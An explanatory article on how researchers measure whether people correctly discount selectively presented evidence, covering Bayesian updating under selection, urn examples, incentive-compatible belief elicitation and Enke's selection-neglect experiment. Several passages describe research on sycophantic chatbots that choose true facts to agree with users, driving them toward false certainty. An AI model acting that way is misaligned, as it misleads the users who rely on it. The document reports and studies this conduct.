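# Measuring whether users correctly discount selectively presented information

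## Selected information and the belief it justifies

Selectively presented information has been picked out of a larger body of evidence by someone who then passes it on. Every item in it may be true. A newspaper prints some of the day's events and leaves out others, and an AI assistant shows a few search results to a user who will never open the rest. To reach a sound conclusion, the recipient needs to consider both the items and what she knows about how they reached her. Researchers in experimental economics, cognitive psychology and, more recently, the study of AI systems test whether people take that knowledge into account. They ask people what they believe after seeing selected evidence, then compare the answers with the belief that the evidence justifies given how it was selected.

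Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether a vacuum cleaner is any good. The shop's website has fifty reviews, and the assistant quotes three favorable ones word for word. If the assistant drew the three at random, the user has learned a good deal, because if only three of the fifty reviews were favorable, a random draw would pick exactly those three once in 19,600 tries. If the assistant looked for favorable reviews to quote, she has learned very little, because it could have found three whether only three of the reviews were favorable or all fifty were. The assistant may also have read all fifty and chosen three that fairly represent them, in which case the quotations are more informative than a random three.

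Checking the quotations for accuracy would not help her, since all of them are accurate. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated chatbot could report only true facts, but on some turns it chose the fact that best agreed with the opinion the user had just expressed, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The simulated user reasoned flawlessly, except that she assumed every fact had been chosen impartially. As the share of sycophantic turns rose, so did the share of conversations in which she reached 99 percent confidence in something false. The increase was already statistically significant when one turn in ten was sycophantic.

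### Bayes' rule when someone chooses the evidence

Probability theory gives an exact account of what the user should conclude. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives. The likelihood is the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards, and Bayes' rule computes it from the other two. For a hypothesis h and data d, in the notation of Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*,

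P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

The denominator sums over all the hypotheses under consideration, so their posteriors add up to one. A shorter form for two hypotheses is that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

The hard part is deciding what counts as d. When an assistant shows a user a favorable review, d is the event that the assistant showed her this review out of everything available, not just the fact that the review exists. The likelihood has to be the probability of that event. Shafto and colleagues treat the likelihood this way, as an account of how data reach a learner, and they point out that most models of learning are built on the assumption that a random process selects the data.

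Written out for a message m, the likelihood has two factors:

P(shown m | h) = Σ P(E | h) × P(selector shows m | E, h)

Here E is a pool of evidence that might have been available, and the sum runs over all such pools. The first factor is the probability of that pool if h is true. The second factor is the selection rule, the process that determines which pieces of the available evidence a person sees. This factor also depends on h, because a selector may know the truth and choose accordingly. The correct posterior is the belief that Bayes' rule gives with this likelihood when the formula uses the actual selection rule.

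The same point explains some well-known puzzles, such as the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a losing door that the contestant did not pick. This time he opens door 3 and reveals a goat. He was certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but had only a one-in-two chance of opening it if the car is behind door 1 (assuming he chooses between two goats at random). Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, and the contestant should switch. A contestant who considered only that the car is not behind door 3 would judge doors 1 and 2 equally likely. That would be correct if the host had opened door 2 or 3 at random and happened to reveal a goat, because he would then have had the same chance of revealing a goat behind door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2.

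Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, attribute the contestant's mistake to a list of possibilities that covers where the car might be but omits what the host would do in each case. They observe that being told a fact may carry more information than the fact itself. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also attributes the error to "conditioning within the wrong sample space". *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982), which deals with puzzles about pairs of objects where at least one has some property, had already recommended a probability model that represents both the outcome and the procedure that produced it.

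### An A from the urn

This example uses numbers from a laboratory experiment on communication in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026). An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and each ball in it carries a letter. The red urn holds 45 percent As, 25 percent Bs, 20 percent Cs and 10 percent Ds. The yellow urn holds 10 percent As, 20 percent Bs, 25 percent Cs and 45 percent Ds. Someone draws balls from the urn, putting each one back before drawing the next, and shows an observer an A. The observer must then judge how likely it is that the urn is red.

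If the A was the only ball drawn, the likelihoods are the urn's own percentages:

P(red | A) = (0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

The equal priors cancel, so from here on the likelihoods are enough.

Suppose instead that the other person drew ten balls, shut her eyes and held up one of them. That ball is still a random draw from the urn. It is an A with probability 0.45 if the urn is red and 0.10 if it is yellow, so the correct posterior is again 0.82. The observer does not see the other nine balls, but has no reason to think that they differ systematically from the one shown.

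A persuader behaves differently. He wants the observer to believe in red whatever the truth is, so he looks through his ten balls and shows the most favorable one. He can show an A unless all ten balls lack one. For a red urn the chance of this success is 1 − 0.55¹⁰ = 0.9975, and for a yellow urn it is 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 0.6513. Hence

P(red | A) = 0.9975 / (0.9975 + 0.6513) = 0.60

The persuader would find an A in about 997 of a thousand red urns and 651 of a thousand yellow ones, so the A still favors red, but only slightly. With fifty balls to look through, he would find an A in practically every red urn and almost every yellow one, since 1 − 0.90⁵⁰ = 0.9948. The correct posterior is then 1 / (1 + 0.9948) = 0.50, the same as the observer's prior.

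A helpful teacher also looks through the balls before choosing. She knows the urn's color and wants the observer to get it right, so she shows whichever of her ten balls best indicates that color. From a red urn, she shows an A whenever she has one, which happens with probability 0.9975. From a yellow urn, she shows a D if she can, otherwise a C, otherwise a B. She shows an A only if all ten balls are As, which has probability 0.10¹⁰, or one in ten billion. After an A, the correct posterior for red is therefore 0.9975 / (0.9975 + 0.0000000001), far above 0.99.

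| How the observer came to see the A | Chance if red | Chance if yellow | Correct posterior for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only ball drawn | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Blind pick from ten | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Persuader's pick from ten | 0.9975 | 0.6513 | 0.60 |
| Persuader's pick from fifty | 1.0000 | 0.9948 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's pick from ten | 0.9975 | 0.0000000001 | above 0.99 |

Real teachers are less reliable than this one, but the result also holds for an imperfect teacher. If the teacher picks blindly one time in ten, an A appears with probability 0.943 from a red urn and 0.010 from a yellow one, and the posterior is still 0.99. Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching also allows for imperfect choices. Their teacher chooses an example with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the truth, raised to a power α. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among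 the examples that fit the truth, and as α grows, she increasingly picks those that produce the strongest belief in it. The learner knows how the teacher chooses and uses her choice probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

### More weight, less weight or the same

Discounting here means adjusting a conclusion for how someone selected the evidence. This adjustment lowers 0.82 to 0.60 or 0.50 for the persuader's A. It goes upward for the teacher's A, although the word "discounting" suggests a reduction.

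Selection can even reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose the persuader with ten balls shows a B. On its own, a B slightly favors red, 0.25 to 0.20, for a posterior of 0.56. But this persuader shows a B only if he has no A to show. The probability that he shows a B is 0.55¹⁰ − 0.30¹⁰ = 0.0025 with a red urn and 0.90¹⁰ − 0.70¹⁰ = 0.3204 with a yellow one, so the correct posterior for red is about 0.008. More generally, the more evidence a persuader has to choose from, the more damaging it is when he shows something mediocre, which Farina and colleagues call a revelation effect. An observer who mildly discounted every message in the same way, moving each belief partway back toward 0.50, would be reasonably accurate after seeing an A but badly wrong after seeing a B.

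No correction is necessary when the selection does not depend on content. Statisticians call the exact condition for this coarsening at random. In one of several equivalent forms that Grünwald and Halpern give, the chance of receiving a given piece of information must be the same in every possible state of the world in which that information is true. For example, an observer might learn that the fourth ball is an A. Under a blind pick, the observer sees the fourth ball one time in ten, whatever the other nine are. A persuader who chooses at random among his As shows the fourth ball for certain if it is his only A, and one time in five if he has five. Red urns yield more As, so the condition fails. An assistant that quoted the three most recent reviews would meet the condition, provided that the product and its buyers had not changed over time. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition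 holds rather rarely, and that in some settings no selection rule could satisfy it.

In the urn example, the most harmful mistake is taking a persuader for a teacher. The observer then treats red as practically certain, although the urn is yellow in about 40% of cases if the persuader had ten balls, and in half of all cases if he had fifty. Taking him for someone who picks blindly is less harmful, since her belief in red is then 0.82. Taking a teacher for a persuader puts her belief as far off as the first mistake does, at 0.60 when she should be nearly certain. But she still leans toward the right color and would only bet too little on it, whereas an observer who is wrongly certain would accept a bet at almost any odds.

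### Taking evidence at face value

The face-value belief is the belief a person would hold if chance had picked the evidence she sees. For an A it is 0.82, regardless of who showed it or how many balls stayed hidden. Selection neglect means drawing conclusions from the shown evidence as if nothing had been left out, and a person who neglects selection completely reports the face-value belief. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, gives the simplest version, in which people estimate the average of a whole set of numbers by averaging the ones on their screen. When chance picks the evidence, the face-value belief equals the correct posterior, so a test can detect neglect only if its selection rule makes the two differ.

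A user can form a face-value belief through correct arithmetic if she is wrong about where her data come from. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She tells a chatbot her current hypothesis, the chatbot generates an example that fits it, and she updates as if the example came from the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users name each hypothesis with probability equal to their belief in it, their average beliefs do not change, so as a group they learn nothing. But a single user who keeps naming the same hypothesis grows increasingly confident in it. In the urn setting, an observer who guesses red would receive balls from a red urn, whatever the color of the urn she is asking about. Two As in a row would raise her face-value belief to 0.95, while the correct posterior would stay at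 0.50.

Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. When a chatbot followed up with random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule. When it chose sequences that obeyed the rule and also fitted the participant's own guess, 8.4 percent found it, and with an unmodified commercial chatbot 5.9 percent did. True examples chosen to fit what people already believe can evidently keep them from discovering the truth. The experiment does not show whether these participants failed to account for how the examples were selected, because someone can hold the correct posterior without finding the rule. A participant who suspected the chatbot of echoing her guess, and rightly concluded that she had learned little, would also have failed to find it.

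An observer can hold the correct posterior and still be wrong about the urn. One who believes 0.60 after the persuader's A has reasoned correctly, yet the urn is yellow in four cases out of ten. Chandra and colleagues simulated a second user who fully understood the chatbot's strategy except for how often it was sycophantic, which she had to estimate during the conversation. When the chatbot reported only true facts, she became nearly certain of something false less often than the naive user did. But once the share of sycophantic turns reached 20 percent, she still did so more often than she would have with an impartial chatbot. A researcher who graded participants by whether they ended up right would therefore mark down some who had reasoned correctly but were unlucky.

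The error at each step of that simulation can be small. On every turn the chatbot holds two facts, each of which points to the true answer with probability 3/5. Suppose a user leans toward the false answer and the chatbot shows her a fact that supports it. Taken at face value, that fact moves her belief in the answer from 0.50 to 0.60. But a chatbot that always picks to please shows a supporting fact unless both of its facts point the other way. It would therefore show one with probability 0.84 if her answer were true and 0.64 if it were false, so the correct posterior is 0.57. A difference of three percentage points would be hard to notice in one answer, but the simulated conversations ran for a hundred turns.

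### What a study has to know

To say that someone has discounted too little, a researcher needs the correct posterior, so she must either set or find out the value of every term in the formula.

The belief that a selected piece of evidence justifies depends on the size of the pool it came from. The persuader's A justifies a belief of 0.79 if he had two balls, 0.60 if he had ten and 0.50 if he had fifty, so a study that records only what people saw has no benchmark. Outside the laboratory, the recipient seldom knows the size of the pool. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyzes a sender whose audience cannot verify whether he left data out, or even how much he had, and concludes that this uncertainty muddles the information in whatever he reports. In the urn example, if the persuader is equally likely to have had one ball or fifty, an A justifies a belief of 0.57. That is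 well below the midpoint between 0.82 and 0.50, the values for one ball and fifty, because a persuader with fifty balls is much more likely to have an A to show.

The selection rule matters even more. With ten balls in the pool and no knowledge of the rule, an A is compatible with almost any belief. If the teacher shows an A, red is practically certain. If a deceiver knew the color and always showed the most misleading ball, he would show an A from a red urn only when he had nothing else, and the correct posterior for red would be about 0.0005. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) credits the statistician Glenn Shafer with arguing that correct updating requires knowing the mechanism that hides part of the data, and with admitting that this mechanism is not always known in practice. The paper proposes a conservative updating rule that avoids unwarranted assumptions about the mechanism.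 It is easier for an experimenter to program the selection rule. When people do the selecting, she has to record what they chose and from which pool.

Partial knowledge of the rule is still useful. Suppose the observer thinks her ten-ball source is equally likely to pick blindly or to be a persuader. The likelihoods of an A are then the averages of the two cases, 0.724 for red and 0.376 for yellow, and the posterior for red is 0.66. Seeing the A also raises her probability that the source is a persuader from 0.50 to 0.75. For chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50 to 70 percent of the time. A source that acted as a persuader 50 percent of the time, and otherwise picked blindly, would justify a belief of 0.66. At 70 percent, the justified belief would be 0.63, so a rough estimate of the rate is good enough in this example.

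The prior is easy to overlook because the urn experiment sets it at one half and announces it. Someone who initially gave red a 20 percent chance should move to 0.28 after seeing the persuader's A, but would move to 0.53 if she took the A at face value. A researcher who wrongly assumed even odds would conclude from the 0.53 that she had discounted more than enough, when she had not discounted at all. Researchers cannot set the prior by announcing it when the subject is vaccines or a product the participant already owns, so they have to measure it before showing any evidence.

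Finally, a participant may report the face-value belief because she does not know the pool, the rule or the prior. If she sees an A without hearing how many balls there were, and answers 0.82, she may have neglected selection, or she may have reasoned soundly from poor information, supposing that there was only one ball. Farina and colleagues made the number of balls common knowledge so that wrong guesses about the pool would not be mistaken for a failure to allow for selection. Enke likewise holds that a clean test requires participants to know the whole process that generates their data, and he checked that they did. One of his control questions asked which numbers the computer would show no matter what, given a certain first guess, and participants had to answer every control question correctly before they could begin the experiment.

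## Paying people to report what they believe

Once participants know the pool, the rule and the prior, the researcher has to measure their conclusions in the same units as the correct posterior. Suppose she asks a participant who has seen the persuader's A how strongly he agrees that the urn is red, on a scale from 1 to 7, and he picks 5. She cannot tell whether his 5 means a probability above or below 0.60, and another participant with the same belief might pick 6. If she asks for a probability instead, she can compare it directly with 0.60 and 0.82. If the question concerns a quantity, such as the average that Enke's participants had to judge, she can ask for an estimate in that quantity's units.

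Economists usually also pay participants for accuracy. Working out how often a persuader would find an A takes effort, and someone on a flat fee earns as much by guessing. Some participants may prefer an answer that makes them look clever or loyal to a cause. The researcher scores each answer only against whether the urn was red, and so can pay people without telling them the correct posterior.

Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible if a participant does best by reporting her true belief. The obvious rule, which pays a dollar times the probability she gave to the true color, is not incentive compatible. If she believes the probability of red is 0.60 and reports 0.60, she expects 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 52 cents, but if she reports 1, she expects 60 cents. Anyone who thinks red is more likely maximizes her expected payment by reporting 1.

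### The quadratic scoring rule

The oldest such rule, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, penalizes the square of the error. A participant who reports probability q for red receives the following shares of some maximum sum:

1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red, and 1 − q² if it is yellow.

If her true belief is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the payment otherwise, so the truth is her single best report. The lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026) reach the same result by setting the derivative to zero. The version above also shows that a false report costs her the square of its distance from the truth.

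The proof assumes that participants care only about the average payment. Most people dislike risk, and a report closer to 0.50 makes the two possible payments more equal. Suppose a participant values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to her. If she believes the probability is 0.82, her best report is about 0.755. A researcher would think that she had started to discount the persuader's A, when she had taken it at face value and lowered her report so that she would be paid more if the urn was yellow.

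### Paying with a chance of a prize

The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, removes this problem by applying the same formula to the chance of winning a fixed prize. With an $8 prize, the participant wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is yellow. She gets either $8 or nothing, so as long as she prefers $8, she wants the largest possible chance of winning it, however much she dislikes risk. The same proof then applies, with "chance of winning" in place of "expected payment".

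An experimenter can run this lottery without mentioning squares to the participant. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn is red, the participant wins if her report is greater than the smaller number. If it is yellow, she wins if her report is less than the larger one. A report of q falls below both numbers with probability (1 − q)² and above both with probability q², so she wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is yellow.

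For someone whose true belief is 0.60, the correct posterior after the ten-ball persuader's A, the chances are as follows.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if yellow | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

### Small penalties for large errors

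Reporting the face-value belief of 0.82 therefore lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by less than five percentage points, an expected loss of about 39 cents. The loss is smaller if only some answers count for payment. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), each answer had a one-in-fifteen chance of counting. At those odds, complete selection neglect would cost a participant less than three cents on average.

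This makes a finding of neglect harder to interpret. A participant who reports 0.82 may be unable to allow for selection, or she may have decided that three cents is not worth the effort. A larger prize raises the penalty in proportion. Changing the formula helps less. Healy shows that every other incentive-compatible rule that pays in chances of a prize has weaker incentives than the quadratic rule around some beliefs. The researcher can also choose a problem in which the correct belief is further from the belief that ignores selection. If the persuader had fifty balls, the correct posterior would be 0.50, and reporting 0.82 would lower her chance of winning the prize by ten percentage points instead of five.

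Flat incentives also mean that hedging barely reduces a participant's overall chance of winning. If she believes the probability of red is 0.82 but reports 0.72, her overall chance falls by only one percentage point. Her chance of winning rises from 0.33 to 0.48 if the urn is yellow and falls from 0.97 to 0.92 if it is red. Reporting 0.82 would still maximize her overall chance, but to see this she must weight each chance by the probability of its color, and people often fail to combine two layers of chance in this way.

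### When people see how the payment works

Danz and colleagues tested whether the binarized rule produces truthful reports by asking students at the University of Pittsburgh a question whose answer was on the screen. They told the students the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example two in ten, and then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. Each student did this ten times, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Every student was told that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning the $8 prize, but groups of about sixty students differed in how much else they learned about the payment.

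| What participants learned about the payment | Wrong reports | Wrong reports when the answer was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the lottery | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who saw the incentives in full were about twice as likely to misreport as those who had only the assurance. Their wrong answers were off by 17 percentage points on average and tended to fall between the correct answer and 50 percent. One student explained that answering 50 percent guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Another group began with only the assurance but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of wrong reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2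 percent in the last two. Danz and colleagues also dropped the belief question and let 162 people choose among the pairs of lotteries that underlie the payment rule. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

The students then saw balls from the selected urn and updated their beliefs, which is closer to the task a study of selection requires. When Bayes' rule gave an intermediate probability, 11.6 percent of answers were exactly 0.50 if students saw the incentives, compared with 2.9 percent if they did not.

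This pull toward 0.50 can make neglect look smaller or larger than it is. Danz and colleagues modeled each report as a mixture of the true belief and 0.50, and they estimated a weight of 0.289 on 0.50 for true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With that weight, people who took the persuader's A entirely at face value would report 0.73 on average instead of 0.82. They would appear to have made two fifths of the correction to the correct posterior of 0.60. After the persuader's B, the correct posterior is 0.008 and the face-value belief is 0.56. People who reasoned perfectly would report about 0.15 and appear to have neglected selection somewhat.

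Danz and colleagues showed that the problem can overturn a published conclusion. They repeated an experiment on competition in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants received only the assurance, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally skilled women did. When participants received full information about the incentives, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The same three economists, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, later reviewed the field in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

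Healy and Kagel did not find this effect in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They put participants in pairs who had to agree on a single answer, and read their chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Of 61 pairs who saw the binarized rule, about ten discussed what the payoff calculator showed for different answers, but at most two gave an answer that differed from their stated belief. When participants answered alone and 12 of 20 marbles were red, 96.6 percent of those under the binarized rule correctly answered 60 percent, compared with 92.1 percent of those who saw no payment details. Healy wonders whether the Pittsburgh screens contributed to the errors there. Participants clicked on a slider instead of typing a number, and the true probability, which changed from one screen to the next, may have been displayed too small.

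The chat evidence bears directly on motive and makes widespread scheming unlikely. The marble question is weaker evidence because its answer is close to 0.50, leaving little room to move toward the center. Danz and colleagues found no effect of information when the true probability was exactly 0.5. Healy and Kagel also tested the linear scheme that rewards false certainty. Only one of more than thirty participants mentioned the opportunity, and that person's partner dismissed the idea. Many participants may not pay attention to the incentives, in which case an incentive-compatible rule helps less than its proof implies.

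Some bias toward the middle would remain even if everyone reported honestly. Enke and Graeber find in *Cognitive uncertainty* that people who are unsure how to solve a problem give answers that respond too little to the true probabilities and move toward an intermediate value. In this case the beliefs themselves lie near the middle, so a better payment rule would not change them.

### The advice that has come out of the dispute

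The two camps largely agree on how to present the payment. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the verbal description distorted reports only slightly more than the bare assurance did, and Healy would also explain the payment in the instructions and keep it off the screen where people answer. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution because the payment is supposed to encourage truthful reports, yet it works best when people know little about it. They suggest coarser questions with larger differences in reward between answers, such as asking which color is more likely and paying only if the answer turns out to be right. That question would help little in the urn example, since people would answer red whether they put its probability at 0.60 or 0.82. Asking whether the probability of red is above or below 0.70 would distinguish the two beliefs.

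Healy now recommends a different mechanism in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page that refers readers to his handbook chapter with Greg Leo, *Belief Elicitation: A User's Guide* (2025), for details. The mechanism is a price list with a row for each percentage. In every row, the participant chooses between $10 if the urn is red and $10 with the percentage chance on that row. Someone who thinks the chance of red is 60% should prefer the bet on red up to row 60 and the stated chance after that. She types in a single number, the computer uses it to fill in the rows, and one row chosen at random determines her payment. If she types 82, she gets the bet on red in rows 61 to 82, where she would rather have had the stated chance. Lying can't help her as long as she prefers the better option in each row, and she doesn't have to combine two layers of chance to see this.

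A drawback of using the price list to measure neglect is that its penalties are even smaller than the binarized rule's. Reporting 82 instead of 60 makes a difference in about 22 rows out of 100 and lowers the chance of winning the prize by an average of 11 percentage points in those rows. The overall loss is therefore about 2.4 points, half the loss under the binarized rule.

Healy also advises against asking for the mean when researchers want an estimate of a number, because eliciting a mean requires further assumptions about how people value chances. He suggests asking for the most likely value and paying if the answer falls within a set distance of the truth, or asking for the median.

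### Paid and unpaid answers

A simpler method is just to ask participants what they believe, which economists call introspection. *Cognitive heterogeneity and complex belief elicitation* (Burfurd and Wilkening, 2021) compared introspection with the stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which has the same incentives as the price list but uses one random number instead of a list. If the number exceeds the participant's stated probability, she plays a lottery with the number as her chance of winning. Otherwise, she wins if the event occurs.

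Burfurd and Wilkening first used a separate task to identify people whose choices were consistent with probabilistic reasoning. Errors differed less between easy and hard problems under the paid mechanism than under introspection, which they take as a sign that the mechanism made people think more carefully. But it also widened the gap in errors between the people identified in the first task and everyone else. So if a study using this mechanism finds more neglect among people who are poor at probability, part of the difference may come from the mechanism itself.

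More recent online results favor introspection (asking unpaid questions). Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, find that the binarized rule produces systematically larger errors than introspection. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduces accuracy, though by less, and both methods take participants more time and effort. Skill with probabilities helped people under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), an earlier comparison, found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and either mechanism when the experimenter supplied the probabilities.

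Danz and colleagues read the older literature as showing that payment improves answers, whereas Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, conclude from their review that unpaid introspection does about as well as complex payment methods. They conjecture that simple payments would do better than both, but found very few studies that had tried them. Unpaid answers now look like a reasonable choice for neutral questions about urns, but that may not hold for questions on which participants have a side. Someone reading selected evidence about her own party has a reason to shade her answer, and experiments that supply the probabilities cannot show whether payment would make her shade it less.

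### Asking before and after

When the researcher has to measure the prior, asking for it before presenting the information also lets her compare each person's earlier and later answers, so differences in how people use a slider matter less. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, a study of how people judge whether a piece of information is relevant, collected beliefs before and after for this reason. Its second experiment found that stating those beliefs influenced the relevance judgments that followed.

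In a study of selection, asking participants for a prior first could bias their final answers in two ways. A participant who has just typed 0.50 may stay close to it, and after the persuader's A that would look like discounting. She may also realize that the study is about whether the evidence sways her, and become warier than she would be at home. The size of these effects is hard to predict. Healy's survey includes two experiments on contributions to a common fund in which belief questions changed behavior, lowering contributions in one and raising them in the other, and several experiments on other games that found no change. A researcher can measure the effect in her own study by asking a random half of the participants for a prior and comparing the final answers of the two halves.

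She also has to decide which answers to pay for. If every answer counts, a participant can hedge by erring high on one and low on another. Paying for one answer chosen at random prevents this, and Healy, in *Explaining the BDM*, notes that it is incentive compatible as long as people never choose an option that is plainly worse. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2022), in *By chance or by choice?*, for example, paid participants for either their earlier or their later belief. However, paying for only one answer weakens the incentive on each.

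### Rounding and misunderstanding

Many people answer in tens, and no realistic payment will stop them. Rounding to the nearest ten moves a report by at most five percentage points, which under the binarized rule lowers the chance of winning the prize by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Healy shows that when people may answer only in steps, quadratic rules are the only incentive-compatible rules that make the step nearest to their belief the best answer. Rounding does little harm when the benchmarks are 0.60 and 0.82. But in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the justified belief after a single fact was 0.57 and the face-value belief was 0.60, so someone who answers in tens would report 0.60 in both cases. A larger sample would not help, because everyone who answers in tens would round 0.57 up to 0.60.

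Mistakes about the task are more serious. Even without payment details to distract them, Danz and colleagues' participants failed to repeat a probability shown on the screen about one time in five. In a study of selection, researchers could mistake errors like these for neglect or discounting. Including a few questions that state the correct answer shows how common these errors are.

Comprehension tests catch some confusion before it reaches the data, but dropping everyone who fails can make the groups less comparable. In an online experiment in Healy's slides, 98 percent of participants passed when they received no payment details, and 86 percent passed when the binarized rule was on the decision screen. Keeping only those who passed would remove 2 percent of the first group but 14 percent of the second, so the second group would lose more of the participants who understood least.

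### When nobody can check the answer

Every rule so far bases payment on an outcome the experimenter can check. She knows the urn's color, but she cannot look up whether a policy will do good, and she may be unable to verify what a participant says about his own life.

One solution is to base the payment on something related that the researcher can observe. *Eliciting health beliefs* asked people to bet on whether a randomly chosen respondent to an earlier survey had answered yes to a question about flu infection, and paid up to $20 under the quadratic rule. The bet measures beliefs about what respondents said, which may differ from beliefs about who had the flu if respondents misremember or misdiagnose themselves.

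In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method that scores answers without a known outcome. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so answers that are more common than people expected score higher. If 30 percent give an answer and the average prediction was 20 percent, it scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. The method also penalizes poor predictions. In a large group, and under some assumptions about how opinions are related, each person does best by answering honestly if everyone else does. But the method rewards honesty, so a participant who sincerely takes selected evidence at face value can score as well as one who discounts it properly.

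For many everyday questions, a researcher can offer a bet on a closely related question that is easy to settle. Suppose a shopper has read three favorable reviews of a vacuum cleaner. Since the researcher can't settle a bet on whether the vacuum is good, he can have her bet on whether a review drawn at random from all fifty on the website is favorable, and check the answer immediately.

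## Selection neglect measured against a matched control

Enke combined a known selection rule with paid estimates in an experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, with replacement, from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely, and participants estimated their average. Before participants saw any of the draws, the best estimate was 100.

The computer first showed a participant one of the six draws, picked at random, and asked whether the average was above or below 100. It then showed her every remaining draw on the same side of 100 as her guess. If there were fewer than three, it added randomly chosen draws from the other side until she had three new numbers. She then gave her estimate. If she had guessed "above", any draws she didn't see were therefore low, much as a social network may leave out stories that contradict what its users have said. The computer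 followed a fixed rule, so participants did not have to work out anyone's motives.

Enke took unusual care to make sure participants understood this rule. They had ten minutes to read the written instructions before answering control questions, which appeared three or four to a screen to slow down trial and error. An experimenter monitoring all the screens from a control room went over to anyone who seemed stuck, and excluded people who still did not understand. Each participant completed eight tasks, two at a time. One randomly chosen answer determined a payment of up to €18. Nine times out of ten, that answer was an estimate rather than a first guess, and errors in the estimate carried a quadratic penalty.

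### The first task, worked through

In the first task, the first draw was 130, so a sensible participant guessed "above". Two of the other draws, 130 and 150, were also above 100. The program showed her both and added a 70 to make three. She now saw 130, 130, 150 and 70.

Anyone who knows the rule can tell that the two missing draws are below 100. Each is equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90, so 70 is the best guess for both, and the correct estimate is

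(130 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 103.33

The true average was 96.67, because both missing draws happened to be 50. No participant could have known that, so Enke compared answers with 103.33. A participant who forgot about the missing draws would average the four on her screen and answer 480 / 4 = 120. (One table in the paper prints 122 for this figure, but Enke's formula gives 120.)

The neglect parameter locates an answer between these two benchmarks:

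neglect = (answer − correct estimate) / (visible average − correct estimate)

The measure is 0 when the answer equals the correct estimate and 1 when it equals the visible average. An answer of 110 gives (110 − 103.33) / (120 − 103.33) = 6.67 / 16.67 = 0.4.

The denominator has a simple form. Suppose N of the six draws are visible and average v, and each missing draw has an expected value of m. The correct estimate is then [Nv + (6 − N)m] / 6, and subtracting it from v leaves

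visible average − correct estimate = (6 − N)/6 × (v − m)

In the first task, the two benchmarks differ by 2/6 × (120 − 70) = 16.67. This gap is large when many draws are missing and they differ greatly from the visible ones. When the gap is small, a small error in an answer produces a large neglect value. Across all versions of the experiment, neglect values for single answers ranged from −21 to 12.7. Enke therefore analyzed medians as well as averages, and for the averages he either capped values at −3 and 3 or dropped those outside that range.

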